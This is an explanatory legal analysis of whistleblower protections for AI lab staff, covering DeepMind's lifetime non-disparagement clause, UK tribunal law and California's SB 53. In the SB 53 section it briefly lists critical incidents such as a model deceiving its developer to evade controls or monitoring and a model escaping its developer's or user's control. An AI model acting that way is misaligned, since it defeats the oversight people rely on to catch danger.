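A judge deciding whether to enforce the clause would have to consider Article 10, which the European Court of Human Rights has read broadly in favour of employees. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), a Luxembourg court had fined an employee of the accountancy firm PwC €1,000 for giving a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. The European Court held that the fine violated his freedom of expression. It accepted that a disclosure can be in the public interest even when it reveals no illegal or improper conduct, if it informs an important public debate.

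British courts have to take decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, such as *Halet*, into account but don't have to follow them. *Halet* should help, for example, a researcher who reveals how the Pentagon agreement works, even if Google has broken no law. Google would answer that *Halet* was about a criminal fine, and that a person can agree by contract to limit what she says.

A court would probably refuse to enforce the lifetime ban against a former researcher's honest criticism on a matter of public importance. A ban that has no time limit, comes in a standard contract and protects no secret is hard to defend. But the researcher would have to rely on arguments from related areas of law and pay lawyers to make them.

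### Stopping publication in advance

Google could ask the High Court for an injunction before an article appears, but only if it knew the article was coming. It might find out from the journalist, because responsible reporters ask a company to comment before they publish. In *ABC*, according to 5RB, the companies sued immediately after the Telegraph's reporter contacted them.

An applicant for a temporary injunction usually has to show only that there is a serious issue to try and that granting the order would be fairer than refusing it. Section 12 of the Human Rights Act sets a higher test when the order would restrict free expression. The court must be satisfied that the applicant is "likely" to establish at trial that publication should not be allowed.

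The House of Lords explained this test in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004). An applicant must normally show that it will *probably* win at trial, but a lower chance can be enough if publication would do extremely serious harm, or if the court needs a short time to consider the case properly. In that case, a nightclub company had dismissed its accountant, Banerjee, who then gave the Liverpool Echo documents about alleged corruption involving a director and a council official. The Lords lifted the injunction against the Echo because the public had a serious interest in the story.

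Google would have to show that it would probably defeat all the researcher's arguments about section 43J, public policy and free expression. This would be difficult if she only wanted to express an opinion about a contract that newspapers had already described. It would be easier if her article included unpublished test results, because a court can't make them secret again after publication. The risk of immediate and irreversible damage from customers' reactions influenced the Court of Appeal in *ABC*, and Google could claim a similar risk.

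Libel law creates another difficulty for Google, because a court almost never stops an alleged libel before trial if the author says she will prove it true. Judges are wary of claimants who try to avoid this rule by bringing a different kind of claim to protect their reputations, so Google might not escape it by suing for breach of contract. In 2010 a High Court judge refused to continue an injunction for the footballer John Terry, partly because he thought Terry's real concern was his reputation, especially with sponsors, rather than his privacy. A non-disparagement clause has hardly any purpose except protecting a reputation. Google's best answer is that its staff agreed to the clause, whereas the people Terry was trying to silence had promised him nothing.

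Even if a court grants an injunction, it might limit its scope. The judges in *ABC* thought the proposed injunction was too wide and narrowed it to the individual incidents and the negotiation and terms of the NDAs, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary. A court might similarly stop a former researcher from publishing Google's test data but let her say that she no longer trusts the company.

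A newspaper that published the researcher's criticism would not have signed the clause. The Telegraph was in difficulty because it had probably known that its sources were breaking a duty of confidence, which can also bind anyone who knowingly receives confidential information. Criticism that reveals nothing confidential does not create that duty, so Google would have to claim that the newspaper induced the researcher to break her contract. That claim would be difficult to win against a publisher reporting on a matter of public interest.

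### Claiming damages afterwards

If Google won a claim for breach of contract, the researcher would have to compensate it for the loss she caused. Suppose she writes that Google's safety culture is a sham, and a hospital group cancels a £2m contract and gives her article as the reason. Google could claim the profit it would have made on that contract. Normally, though, it would struggle to separate the effect of one article from everything else people say about the company. If Alphabet's share price fell on the day of publication, its shareholders would bear most of the loss, not the company that employed her.

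Google might therefore ask for a different measure of damages, such as the fee the researcher would hypothetically have paid for permission to criticise it. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the Supreme Court confined this approach mainly to cases where the breach takes away something like a valuable property right, such as control over confidential information. A right not to be criticised probably doesn't qualify.

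In rare cases, courts make someone who breaks a contract hand over the profits. That happened to the SAS soldier, who was free to publish his memoir but had to account to the government for what he earned from it. A judge is unlikely to treat a blog post about Gemini the same way, but a former DeepMind executive with a large book advance should ask a lawyer about the risk.

The contract might also set a fixed sum for each breach. The charity in Rogerson's case claimed £50,000 under such a term. A court will not enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the employer's legitimate interest. No report mentions a fixed sum in DeepMind's contracts, but the possibility is another reason to read the wording.

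Google might find it cheaper to withhold payments than to sue to recover money, for example when someone is receiving a salary during a non-compete period. But it couldn't assume that every breach would justify this. Wrigleys' *Case Law Review 2020* (2020) describes a case in which an employer had to keep paying a former employee who had broken the confidentiality clause in a settlement. The result could be different if a contract expressly made payment conditional on silence.

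A former employee may fear the cost of defending a claim more than the damages. Even if they win in the High Court, the other side will usually pay much of their legal bill but not all of it, and only at the end of the case.

### When suing is itself unlawful

Google would take a legal risk if it sued over a protected disclosure. In July 2021 the Singapore charity started arbitration against Rogerson, accusing him of breaching the confidentiality agreement and making false claims to extract a settlement. He asked an employment tribunal to treat the arbitration as a detriment. The charity argued that the law gives people immunity for what they do in legal proceedings, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed.

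The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed in December 2025. Lady Justice Andrews thought that, apart from dismissal, few acts were more likely to harm a whistleblower than suing them over the disclosure. She held that the immunity protects what people say in proceedings, whereas Rogerson was complaining that the charity had started them. An employer can be liable even if it believes its claim is fully justified. The charity accepted that lawyers' letters threatening to sue can also be a detriment. The Supreme Court later refused permission to appeal, according to *Rita Dias and Paddy Halliday discuss judicial proceedings immunity*, a podcast from the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

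The court decided only whether this part of Rogerson's claim could go ahead, so it assumed his disclosures were protected. A tribunal still had to decide whether they were in fact protected and whether they were the reason for the arbitration.

If Google sued a former researcher for telling a newspaper about the failed pathogen test, she could therefore use section 43J as a defence in the High Court and claim compensation from an employment tribunal. She would probably have no tribunal claim if Google sued her for saying that selling AI to armies is wrong, because that statement is not a protected disclosure.

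If a researcher's article contained both a protected disclosure of a test result and insults, the parties would argue about why Google sued. The researcher would need to show that the disclosure had materially influenced the decision. Google would say that it had objected only to the insults. That claim would be more convincing if its lawyers had complained only about the insults, and less convincing if their first letter had demanded that she remove the test result.

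### Google's promise not to enforce the clause

An executive's assurance that Google won't enforce the clause against leavers has some legal force, but less than a change to the contract. A promise normally becomes part of a contract only if each side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Google promised to give up a right, but its staff don't appear to have promised anything in return. They could argue that Google benefited because they stayed in their jobs, but Google could reply that it was already paying them to work. Some contracts allow changes only in writing, and the Supreme Court upheld such a term in *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018). If DeepMind's contracts have such a term, an executive's spoken assurance probably hasn't changed them.

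A former employee could instead rely on promissory estoppel, which lets a court stop someone from going back on a clear promise about their legal rights if another person has relied on it and breaking it would be unfair. In the best-known case, *High Trees* (1947), a landlord halved the rent on a block of flats because the war had emptied it. The judge said that the landlord could not have claimed the missing rent for the war years, even though the tenant had given nothing in return.

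The executive's exact words matter, and published accounts of them differ. "We will not enforce this clause" is a clear promise, while "We don't plan to enforce it" only describes a present intention. Staff should keep a copy of what the executive wrote or a note of what they heard.

Estoppel also depends on reliance. A researcher who leaves in December 2026 and publishes an article because Google said it wouldn't sue has a strong defence if Google sues over that article. Liguori has a weaker defence for what she told the BBC in October, because Google gave its assurance in early November and she can't have relied on it when she spoke. The estoppel argument fits her later interviews better. Google normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, but suing her now would be very awkward after its public statements, and a judge could take those statements into account before granting an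 injunction.

Google could probably also withdraw the promise for the future. Estoppel often only suspends a right, which the person who made the promise can revive by giving reasonable notice. If Google told former staff in 2029 that it would enforce the clause from the following January, it couldn't fairly sue over an article from 2027. An article from 2030 would be at risk if a court thought the clause valid. A former employee might argue that withdrawing the promise was unfair because she had relied on it to build a career as an AI commentator. That argument is reasonable, but former staff shouldn't have to depend on it when planning their careers.

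Waiver, which means giving up a right, would add little here, because waiving a future right without getting anything in return usually raises the same questions about reliance and notice.

Google could remove nearly all of this uncertainty with a short deed, a formal document that binds the signer even if they get nothing in return. In it, the researcher's employer would release her from the part of the ban that applies after she leaves, and promise not to sue over anything she has already said. If Google amends existing contracts, as Steinhorn reported on 1 December, staff should check that the change comes from their legal employer and covers people who have already left.

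### Staff who still work at DeepMind

Google's assurance covers only former employees, and a researcher may count as an employee for longer than she expects. She is still employed while she is serving out her notice or on garden leave, which means staying on the payroll without working.

Google can discipline a serving employee who criticises it, instead of suing her. In *Crisp v Apple Retail* (2011), an Apple shop employee criticised the company and its products on a private Facebook page, and a colleague showed the posts to a manager. The employment tribunal held that Apple had dismissed him fairly, partly because it had told staff clearly that protecting its image was important. Other tribunals don't have to follow that decision, but it shows that an employer can sometimes punish criticism without a lifetime clause.

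An employer has less control over opinions that aren't about its business. In *Smith v Trafford Housing Trust* (2012), a housing manager wrote on Facebook that holding gay weddings in churches was "an equality too far". The High Court held that his employer broke his contract by demoting him. By analogy, a DeepMind engineer who writes that governments should ban autonomous weapons is safer than one who writes that Google is helping to build them.

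Discrimination law may protect some ethical objections. The Equality Act 2010 covers philosophical beliefs, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in a moral duty to limit climate change could qualify. A pacifist at DeepMind could probably meet the same test. If Google dismissed her for expressing her pacifism, it would have to show that dismissal was a proportionate response to the way she had expressed it. An engineer's view that the Pentagon agreement was badly negotiated is an opinion about a contract, not a philosophical belief. A belief that AI will probably destroy humanity may or may not qualify, depending on whether it is a forecast that new evidence could change or part of a wider moral outlook.

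### Guidance on clauses that mislead people

A clause can deter people from making disclosures it cannot legally prevent. In March 2018 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice about this. According to Bridgman Baker, the regulator's position is that NDAs can legitimately protect a company's commercial interests and reputation, but that solicitors must not use them to improperly pressure people into withholding legally protected disclosures. The regulator has since revised the notice.

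The notice applies to solicitors, including in-house solicitors, but not to employers as such. A solicitor who drafted DeepMind's clause so that it appeared to ban whistleblowing could face disciplinary action, but that would not make the clause less valid. The notice deals mainly with agreements that settle complaints, although its reasoning applies equally to a contract that a recruit signs before any complaint arises.

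The government's 2015 code of practice on whistleblowing tells employers to make clear that a settlement agreement doesn't prevent disclosures in the public interest. Acas's guidance says employers shouldn't use NDAs to stop whistleblowing and should explain in plain language what an agreement allows. Neither document makes an unclear clause void. The limits on NDAs that the UK government plans to bring into force in 2027 concern harassment and discrimination, so they wouldn't fix the problem of unclear clauses for staff who want to warn about AI.

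The Financial Conduct Authority requires banks to state in any settlement agreement with a worker that nothing in it prevents a protected disclosure. No regulator imposes an equivalent duty on AI companies, but Google could add the same statement to every DeepMind contract. It would lose no rights by doing so, because section 43J already makes void any term that bars a worker from making a protected disclosure.

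## How well the protection works in practice

A researcher whose warning counts as a protected disclosure can still lose her job over it. She can claim compensation, but an employment tribunal will usually not hear the claim for more than a year. The tribunal must then work out why Google dismissed her, mostly from documents that Google holds.

### What a whistleblower can claim

Suppose the researcher has told her manager about the failed pathogen test. If he responds by taking her off safety work or cutting her bonus, she can claim for detriment. If Google sacks her for the report, she can bring a different claim, under different rules, for automatically unfair dismissal. Google can't defend that claim by arguing that the decision was reasonable.

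| | Detriment | Automatically unfair dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any worker, including many contractors | Employees only |
| Against whom | The employer and individual colleagues | The employer |
| Role of the disclosure | More than a trivial influence | The only or main reason |
| Minimum service | None | None |
| Compensation | Financial loss and injury to feelings, with no cap | Financial loss, with no cap |
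| Interim relief | No | Yes |

Uncapped compensation for whistleblowing dismissals is valuable to well-paid AI researchers. In December 2026, the main award for ordinary unfair dismissal can't exceed a year's pay or roughly £120,000, whichever is lower. A senior researcher who forfeits shares when she is sacked could lose far more than that. In January 2027, the government plans to abolish the ordinary cap and cut the service an employee needs for an ordinary claim from two years to six months. An ordinary claim will then be a better alternative for a dismissed researcher who can't prove that she was sacked for her disclosure.

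Colleagues can be personally liable too. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), two directors of an oil company had arranged the dismissal of its chief executive, Alexander Osipov, because of his disclosures. The Court of Appeal held that he could recover the losses caused by his dismissal from the directors, who were liable for about £1.7m. Google can afford to pay awards against it, so the rule helps DeepMind staff mainly as a deterrent, because managers who might have to pay personally have a reason to ask a lawyer before punishing someone.

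Under *Osipov*, a dismissed employee can also avoid the harder test for dismissal by suing the colleague who made the decision, because that is a detriment claim. In *Rice v Wicked Vision* (2025), the Court of Appeal let a dismissed employee hold his employer responsible for such a colleague's decision. The judges doubted that *Osipov* was right but considered themselves bound by it, so the Supreme Court could still rule out such claims.

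### Deadlines and interim relief

The deadline for either claim has traditionally been three months less one day from the dismissal or detriment. The claimant must first contact Acas, which pauses the deadline for up to 12 weeks while Acas tries to arrange a settlement. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the deadline to six months, but only from a date that the government chooses, which it planned to be October 2026 at the earliest. The three-month deadline is safer for a researcher to assume unless a lawyer confirms that the longer one applies to her.

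Waiting for Google to finish an internal investigation doesn't extend the deadline for bringing a claim. Some whistleblowers missed the deadline because they waited, according to Grant Thornton's government-commissioned review, *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). One interviewee, who claimed in time while a grievance was still open, said the employer immediately became defensive.

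Interim relief, a tribunal order that the employer keep paying a dismissed employee until the final hearing, has a much shorter deadline. She must apply within seven days of her last day and show that she is "likely" to prove that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal. Judges read "likely" strictly here, as a "pretty good chance" of success, which means noticeably better than 51%.

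If she gets the order, she keeps the money even if she later loses. Because waits for a hearing are long, that could be worth more than a year's salary, which pressures the employer to settle. But few people can find a lawyer and gather convincing evidence in a week. Tribunals are also becoming stricter. Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*, reports new guidance that reaffirms the strict test for these orders as judges try to reduce the backlog.

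### Proving why the employer acted

A detriment claim requires only that the disclosure had a material influence on the employer, meaning more than a trivial one. The leading case is *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011). Three nurses at a walk-in centre reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications. Other staff turned against them, and managers eventually moved two of the nurses and stopped giving the third any shifts. The nurses lost in the Court of Appeal because the tribunal had accepted that the managers were trying to end a feud that was disrupting the centre.

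Google could use the same defence if it moved a researcher whose teammates refused to work with her. Parliament has since closed part of this gap by letting workers claim against colleagues who bully them over a disclosure. Google would also be liable unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the bullying.

In an unfair dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the sole or principal reason for the dismissal. This is hard to prove in a large company, where the person who signs the dismissal letter may never have heard of the disclosure. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti told her line manager that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation and then created a false record of poor performance. Another manager believed the record and dismissed her in good faith.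 The court held that the disclosure was still the real reason, because someone above Jhuti had hidden it behind an invented one.

The ruling would help a DeepMind researcher whose manager gave her dishonest performance ratings after she reported a dangerous model. It would probably not help if the dishonesty came from a colleague at her own level, or if her manager sincerely thought her work had got worse. A claim can also take years. Newspapers reported in 2023, almost nine years after Jhuti's dismissal, that a tribunal had awarded her about £2.3m and that Royal Mail planned to appeal.

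#### Objecting to the manner of a disclosure

An employer can also win by admitting that the worker made a protected disclosure but arguing that it dismissed her for how she made it. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank's head of internal audit, Kong, told its head of legal that a contract template didn't protect the bank properly. The head of legal felt that Kong had questioned her professional competence and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong.

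The tribunal found that the people who dismissed Kong objected to how she criticised a colleague, not to her concerns about the template. The Court of Appeal upheld that finding, but accepted that tribunals should examine such explanations closely, since almost any disclosure of wrongdoing implies that somebody has done a bad job. Kong won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but that claim is subject to the cap.

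Suppose the DeepMind researcher writes to the head of testing, "The model failed the pathogen test and you released it anyway. Either you can't read a graph or you don't care who dies." Google could say that it dismissed her for the second sentence. The non-disparagement clause would help this defence, because Google could cite a written rule against criticism and say that it did not object to her reporting the test result. She could reply that her anger was part of the warning, but her case would be much easier if she had sent only the first sentence.

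### What the success rates mean

Published success rates for whistleblowing claims range from 3% to 38%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as success.

Grant Thornton analysed official statistics for the seven years to March 2021 and classified 38% of closed whistleblowing claims as ending in the employee's favour, compared with 42% for tribunal claims of all kinds. Its review also cites two reports by interested organisations that put the success rate after a full hearing at 3% to 21%. The law-firm summary by Paterson, in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, gives about 4%.

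An invented example shows how all these figures could be right. Suppose 100 whistleblowers bring claims. Thirty-five settle, 45 withdraw or have their claims thrown out early, and 20 go to a full hearing, where four win. The success rate is 4% of all claims, 20% of claims that reach a hearing, or 39% if settlements count as successes.

A settlement may be a good result or a very poor one. One claimant might get two years' salary, and another might accept £3,000 because she has run out of money. Employers usually keep the terms confidential, so the statistics don't show which settlements were good.

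The figures also leave out people who never brought a claim. Some had no reason to, because their employer listened and fixed the problem, and leaving them out makes whistleblowing look worse than it is. Others accepted their punishment or never spoke up, and leaving them out has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which group is larger.

Even the count of claims is unreliable, because it depends on which boxes claimants tick on a form. The official data also stopped showing outcomes by type of claim in 2021. In 2023, Grant Thornton had an AI model read six years of published judgments to get better information, but abandoned the attempt because the model made too many mistakes. Current models could probably do this well, and the results would be more useful than any of the percentages now in circulation.

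### Waiting times, costs and awards

The average employment claim took 59.6 weeks from start to finish in April 2026, nearly three months longer than a year before. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* reports these figures from an insurer's analysis of official data. Contested whistleblowing claims probably take longer, because the average includes simple disputes about unpaid wages and cases that settled early.

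The wait is likely to grow. In 2025/26, new cases rose 36% while tribunals closed almost 13% fewer. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reported in September that new claims were still rising and the number of closed cases was still falling.

Whistleblowing claims are growing particularly fast. *Whistleblowing in the UK* (Howard, 2025) reports a 92% rise between 2015 and 2023, and *Employment tribunal cases on the rise*, by the consultancy Peninsula, reports a 112% rise in the year to early 2026. The experts interviewed in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) disagreed about whether the cause was better protection, worse corporate governance or AI tools that help people write complaints quickly, so the increase does not prove that retaliation has doubled.

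Starting a claim is free, and a researcher who loses doesn't normally have to pay Google's legal costs. But she must pay her own lawyers even if she wins. Paterson reports that claimants' costs can run to tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. Legal aid isn't available unless the claim also involves discrimination. Insurance may cover a claim, but one whistleblower told Grant Thornton that the insurer wanted an expensive assessment of the case before it would help.

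Grant Thornton's review cites awards to successful claimants of £100,000 to more than £1m, but these come from a report that picked out large awards. Other sources in the review describe typical compensation as low, and official statistics don't appear to give an average for whistleblowing cases. One person interviewed for the review won but was still worse off than if they had kept quiet.

A tribunal also won't fix the problem the whistleblower reported. Even if the researcher wins £400,000, the tribunal can't order Google to withdraw the model or repeat the pathogen test.

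### What whistleblowers and employers told researchers

The government's 2025 review is the fullest recent study of the system. For the review, Grant Thornton read 67 publications, ran six focus groups and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, 8 employers and 13 regulators and other prescribed persons in late 2023. Most of the whistleblowers believed their employers had victimised them, and most hadn't known their legal rights when they first spoke up. Some described employers who delivered large numbers of documents late at night, dragged out hearings or held back any settlement offer until shortly before trial.

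The interviews with these fourteen people are evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because the sample was small and not random. Grant Thornton asked campaigning and support organisations to suggest participants, and it warns that people whose concerns were quietly resolved are hard to find. For these reasons, it reached no overall conclusion on whether the law works.

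In 2013, the charity Protect, then called Public Concern at Work, and the University of Greenwich published a larger study of 1,000 people who had called the charity's legal advice line for whistleblowers. About three-quarters said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 15% said their employer had dismissed them. People whose employers respond well have less need to call an advice line, so these percentages probably overstate the risk. The study is also old and predates the right to claim against colleagues.

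More recently, Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) described research on well-known British scandals in which organisations failed to act on whistleblowers' warnings, costing taxpayers hundreds of millions of pounds. The research can't show how often organisations ignore such warnings, because Protect chose cases that had already become scandals.

### What is known about Google's reporting channels

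Google tells staff in its public code of conduct to speak up when they think something is wrong. They can go to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline, and the code prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the law or company policy.

A DeepMind researcher can't tell from the code what would happen to a report about a dangerous model, including whether anybody outside the product's management would read it, how soon she would get an answer, and whether she could appeal to the board. Google may have good answers in its internal documents, but it doesn't appear to have published a full whistleblowing policy or the number of AI safety reports it receives.

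The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* compared seven leading AI companies. Only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. The institute campaigns on risks from advanced AI and favours much stricter control of it, but anyone can check whether a policy is public. A published policy isn't necessarily a good one, and Google's private policy could be better than OpenAI's, although staff and outsiders can't compare them.

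Most respondents to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey didn't know whether their company had a policy. They may not be representative, because a group that helps whistleblowers may mainly reach people who are already worried. But those people have the most reason to look for a policy, so the result is still discouraging. No comparable survey of DeepMind staff appears to be public.

There is more information about how Google has handled objections to its contracts. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. The proposal had produced no result by the time Google signed the Pentagon agreement, which senior managers had insisted the company wouldn't do. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging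 people to trust its leaders.

These accounts come from two critics who resigned. They suggest that a DeepMind researcher can get the chief executive's attention without being punished, which is more than many whistleblowers manage, but that she may get nothing beyond his attention.

### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows what can happen when a technology company does enforce a non-disparagement term. She was a director of global public policy at Facebook, now part of Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement promising not to disparage the company. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that she was paid $780,000.

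In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's leaders of mistreating staff and courting the Chinese government. Meta went to a private arbitrator in the United States, as her agreement with the company allowed. Within days of publication, the arbitrator issued an emergency order that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. He didn't rule on whether the book was true, because even true statements could break her promise not to disparage the company. The order didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

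Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach, according to the lawsuit Wynn-Williams filed in California in June 2026. At that rate, 16 critical remarks would cost her more than the severance payment. Meta said in 2025 that she had not yet had to pay anything.

*Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Sarah Wynn-Williams's allegation that Meta sent people to photograph her at public events. She also says the company objected when she sat silently on a panel at a British literary festival, because the other speakers were critics of Meta.

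In her lawsuit, she asks a federal judge to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement, which she says she signed under duress. She also accuses Meta of violating her constitutional right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. Meta replies that she took a large payment in return for her promise, that an arbitrator has already found that she broke it, and that the book is full of false claims. It also says she is suing to sell books. The arbitrator's interim ruling was still in force in late November 2026, when she gave a lecture in London without discussing her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

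Like the DeepMind clause, her agreement covered criticism whether or not it was true and had no end date, so Meta could enforce it nearly eight years after she left.

The differences between Wynn-Williams's case and theirs mostly favour DeepMind's staff. She agreed to stay silent when she left Meta, in return for a large sum, whereas DeepMind's researchers accept the clause as part of a job offer. Her agreement also let Meta use private arbitration, while an English court would have to apply section 43J and consider freedom of expression before it silenced anyone. Meta had also given her no assurance like Google's.

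It would therefore be wrong to predict that Google could get the same order against Liguori. But a researcher who reads about Wynn-Williams in the news may not know how Californian arbitration differs from the High Court. The researcher will notice that a former employee criticised a technology company and spent the next 20 months under a gagging order.

### Whether existing channels are enough

Google's argument is strongest for ordinary safety faults. If a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, her manager will probably want to know, since Google doesn't want to injure its users or attract bad publicity. She can report it by email and may never need a lawyer. No public account describes DeepMind punishing anyone for a report of this kind, and Liguori kept her job for more than a year after she first complained about Nimbus.

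The reporting channels seem weaker when an employee is worried about a decision senior management made. If executives knew about a failed pathogen test and chose to release the model, an ethics helpline would probably send her complaint to people who work for those executives. She could go to a regulator, but she may not know which one.

The staff have little direct evidence that fear silences people, but they can point to the example of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google in the United States. She left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper that questioned the technology behind Google's search engine. She said Google had fired her, while the company said she had resigned (Fortune, 2020). A UK tribunal would have to resolve this kind of disagreement, and her paper might not have counted as a protected disclosure.

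Like the small risk of a lawsuit, a 3% chance of dismissal can reasonably deter a researcher even if she is sure her disclosure is protected. If she is in Britain on a skilled worker visa, she may have only about 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, and uncapped compensation in 2028 won't help her do that in time.

The public evidence supports the staff's view that the law leaves them with much of the risk. As Google says, nobody has shown its reporting channels failing to deal with a dangerous model, but Google holds nearly all the information that could settle whether they have. It could publish its whistleblowing policy, the number of safety reports it receives each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still work there.

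## Whether California's SB 53 would protect these staff better

If DeepMind's safety researchers worked in California, SB 53 would protect some of them better than UK law does. It makes retaliation easier to prove, and it requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report. But it covers only employees whose jobs involve the most serious risks from AI, it doesn't protect warnings to the press, and it probably doesn't apply in London.

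### Which employees SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it deals with what AI companies must publish. The whistleblower rules are in a short chapter that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the state's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2.

These rules bind a "frontier developer", which means anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliated companies, had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year. Alphabet's revenue is hundreds of times that figure.

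A "covered employee" is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
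- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hypothetical researcher with the failed pathogen test is a covered employee if her job is to test models for such dangers. Liguori, who used AI to route electricity, probably wouldn't have been one, even if she had found the same result on a shared dashboard. An engineer who trains Gemini and sometimes fixes safety faults is a harder case. She could argue that "addressing" is a broad word and that courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Google could reply that nearly every engineer fixes faults, so her reading would exclude hardly anyone.

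*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection. The final definition of "covered employee" doesn't mention contractors or former employees. The omission of former employees matters for a clause like DeepMind's, which lasts for life, because a Californian court would first have to decide whether someone who has left is still covered. UK law expressly includes former workers.

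Other employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblowing law. It protects someone who tells a government agency or a superior about a suspected breach of the law, and SB 53 leaves it in force. A Californian engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that Google had broken SB 53, but she would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no law.

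### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
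- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. She can instead report a breach of the Act's transparency rules, such as Google ignoring its published safety framework.

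The failed pathogen test fits this definition well. A researcher's 5% estimate of catastrophe also fits, provided she has evidence about a particular model. SB 53 requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, not that disaster be likely, so she avoids the argument over *Kraus v Penna*. A 5% chance that a release will lead to mass casualties is surely material. "The race to superintelligence is reckless" would still not qualify, because it doesn't identify a specific danger.

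SB 53's thresholds exclude many warnings that UK law protects. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice and 200 people die at home over a year. That is four times SB 53's threshold, but the deaths don't come from a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list. In Britain, a warning could be protected if there was evidence that the chatbot was endangering one patient.

SB 53 also has a gap for purely financial disasters. An AI agent that stole $2bn from banks would meet the definition of catastrophic risk. But to be protected, an employee must also show a danger to public health or safety, and a theft may not be one.

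The exclusion most relevant to DeepMind is for the "lawful activity of the federal government". Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", so the exclusion covers almost exactly what Liguori and Kirsch objected to. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

A covered employee might still be able to report that a model could evade its military users' control, because she could argue that the risk came from the model and not from the government's lawful activity. No court appears to have considered this argument.

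### Who may hear the warning

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. She may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline and doesn't have to tell the company first.

California's system is simpler than the UK's. A researcher in California can warn a single official about a dangerous model, and that official also enforces the state's AI law. Her colleague in London has to work out whether to tell the health secretary, Camden council or somebody else, and must believe that her allegation is substantially true.

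But SB 53 gives no protection to someone who tells a journalist, a professor or the readers of X, however serious the danger. UK law sometimes protects a worker who goes to the press, most easily if she has already told her employer and it has failed to act. SB 53 also doesn't cover reports to foreign authorities, so a Californian researcher who sent the failed test to the UK's AI Security Institute would have no claim under the Californian law.

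The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents to it and members of the public may. An employee who wrote to that office would probably have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers government agencies generally.

#### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report in question.

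If the researcher reported the failed pathogen test through this channel on 10 January, Google would have to update her about a month later and show its directors the report within the quarter. If she accused one director of suppressing the test, Google would still have to show the report to the others. UK law doesn't require AI companies to run such a channel.

Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving them a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. This could help with the low awareness of company policies that the AI Whistleblower Initiative found. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the workplace notices but thinks the law's protections for whistleblowers fall short overall.

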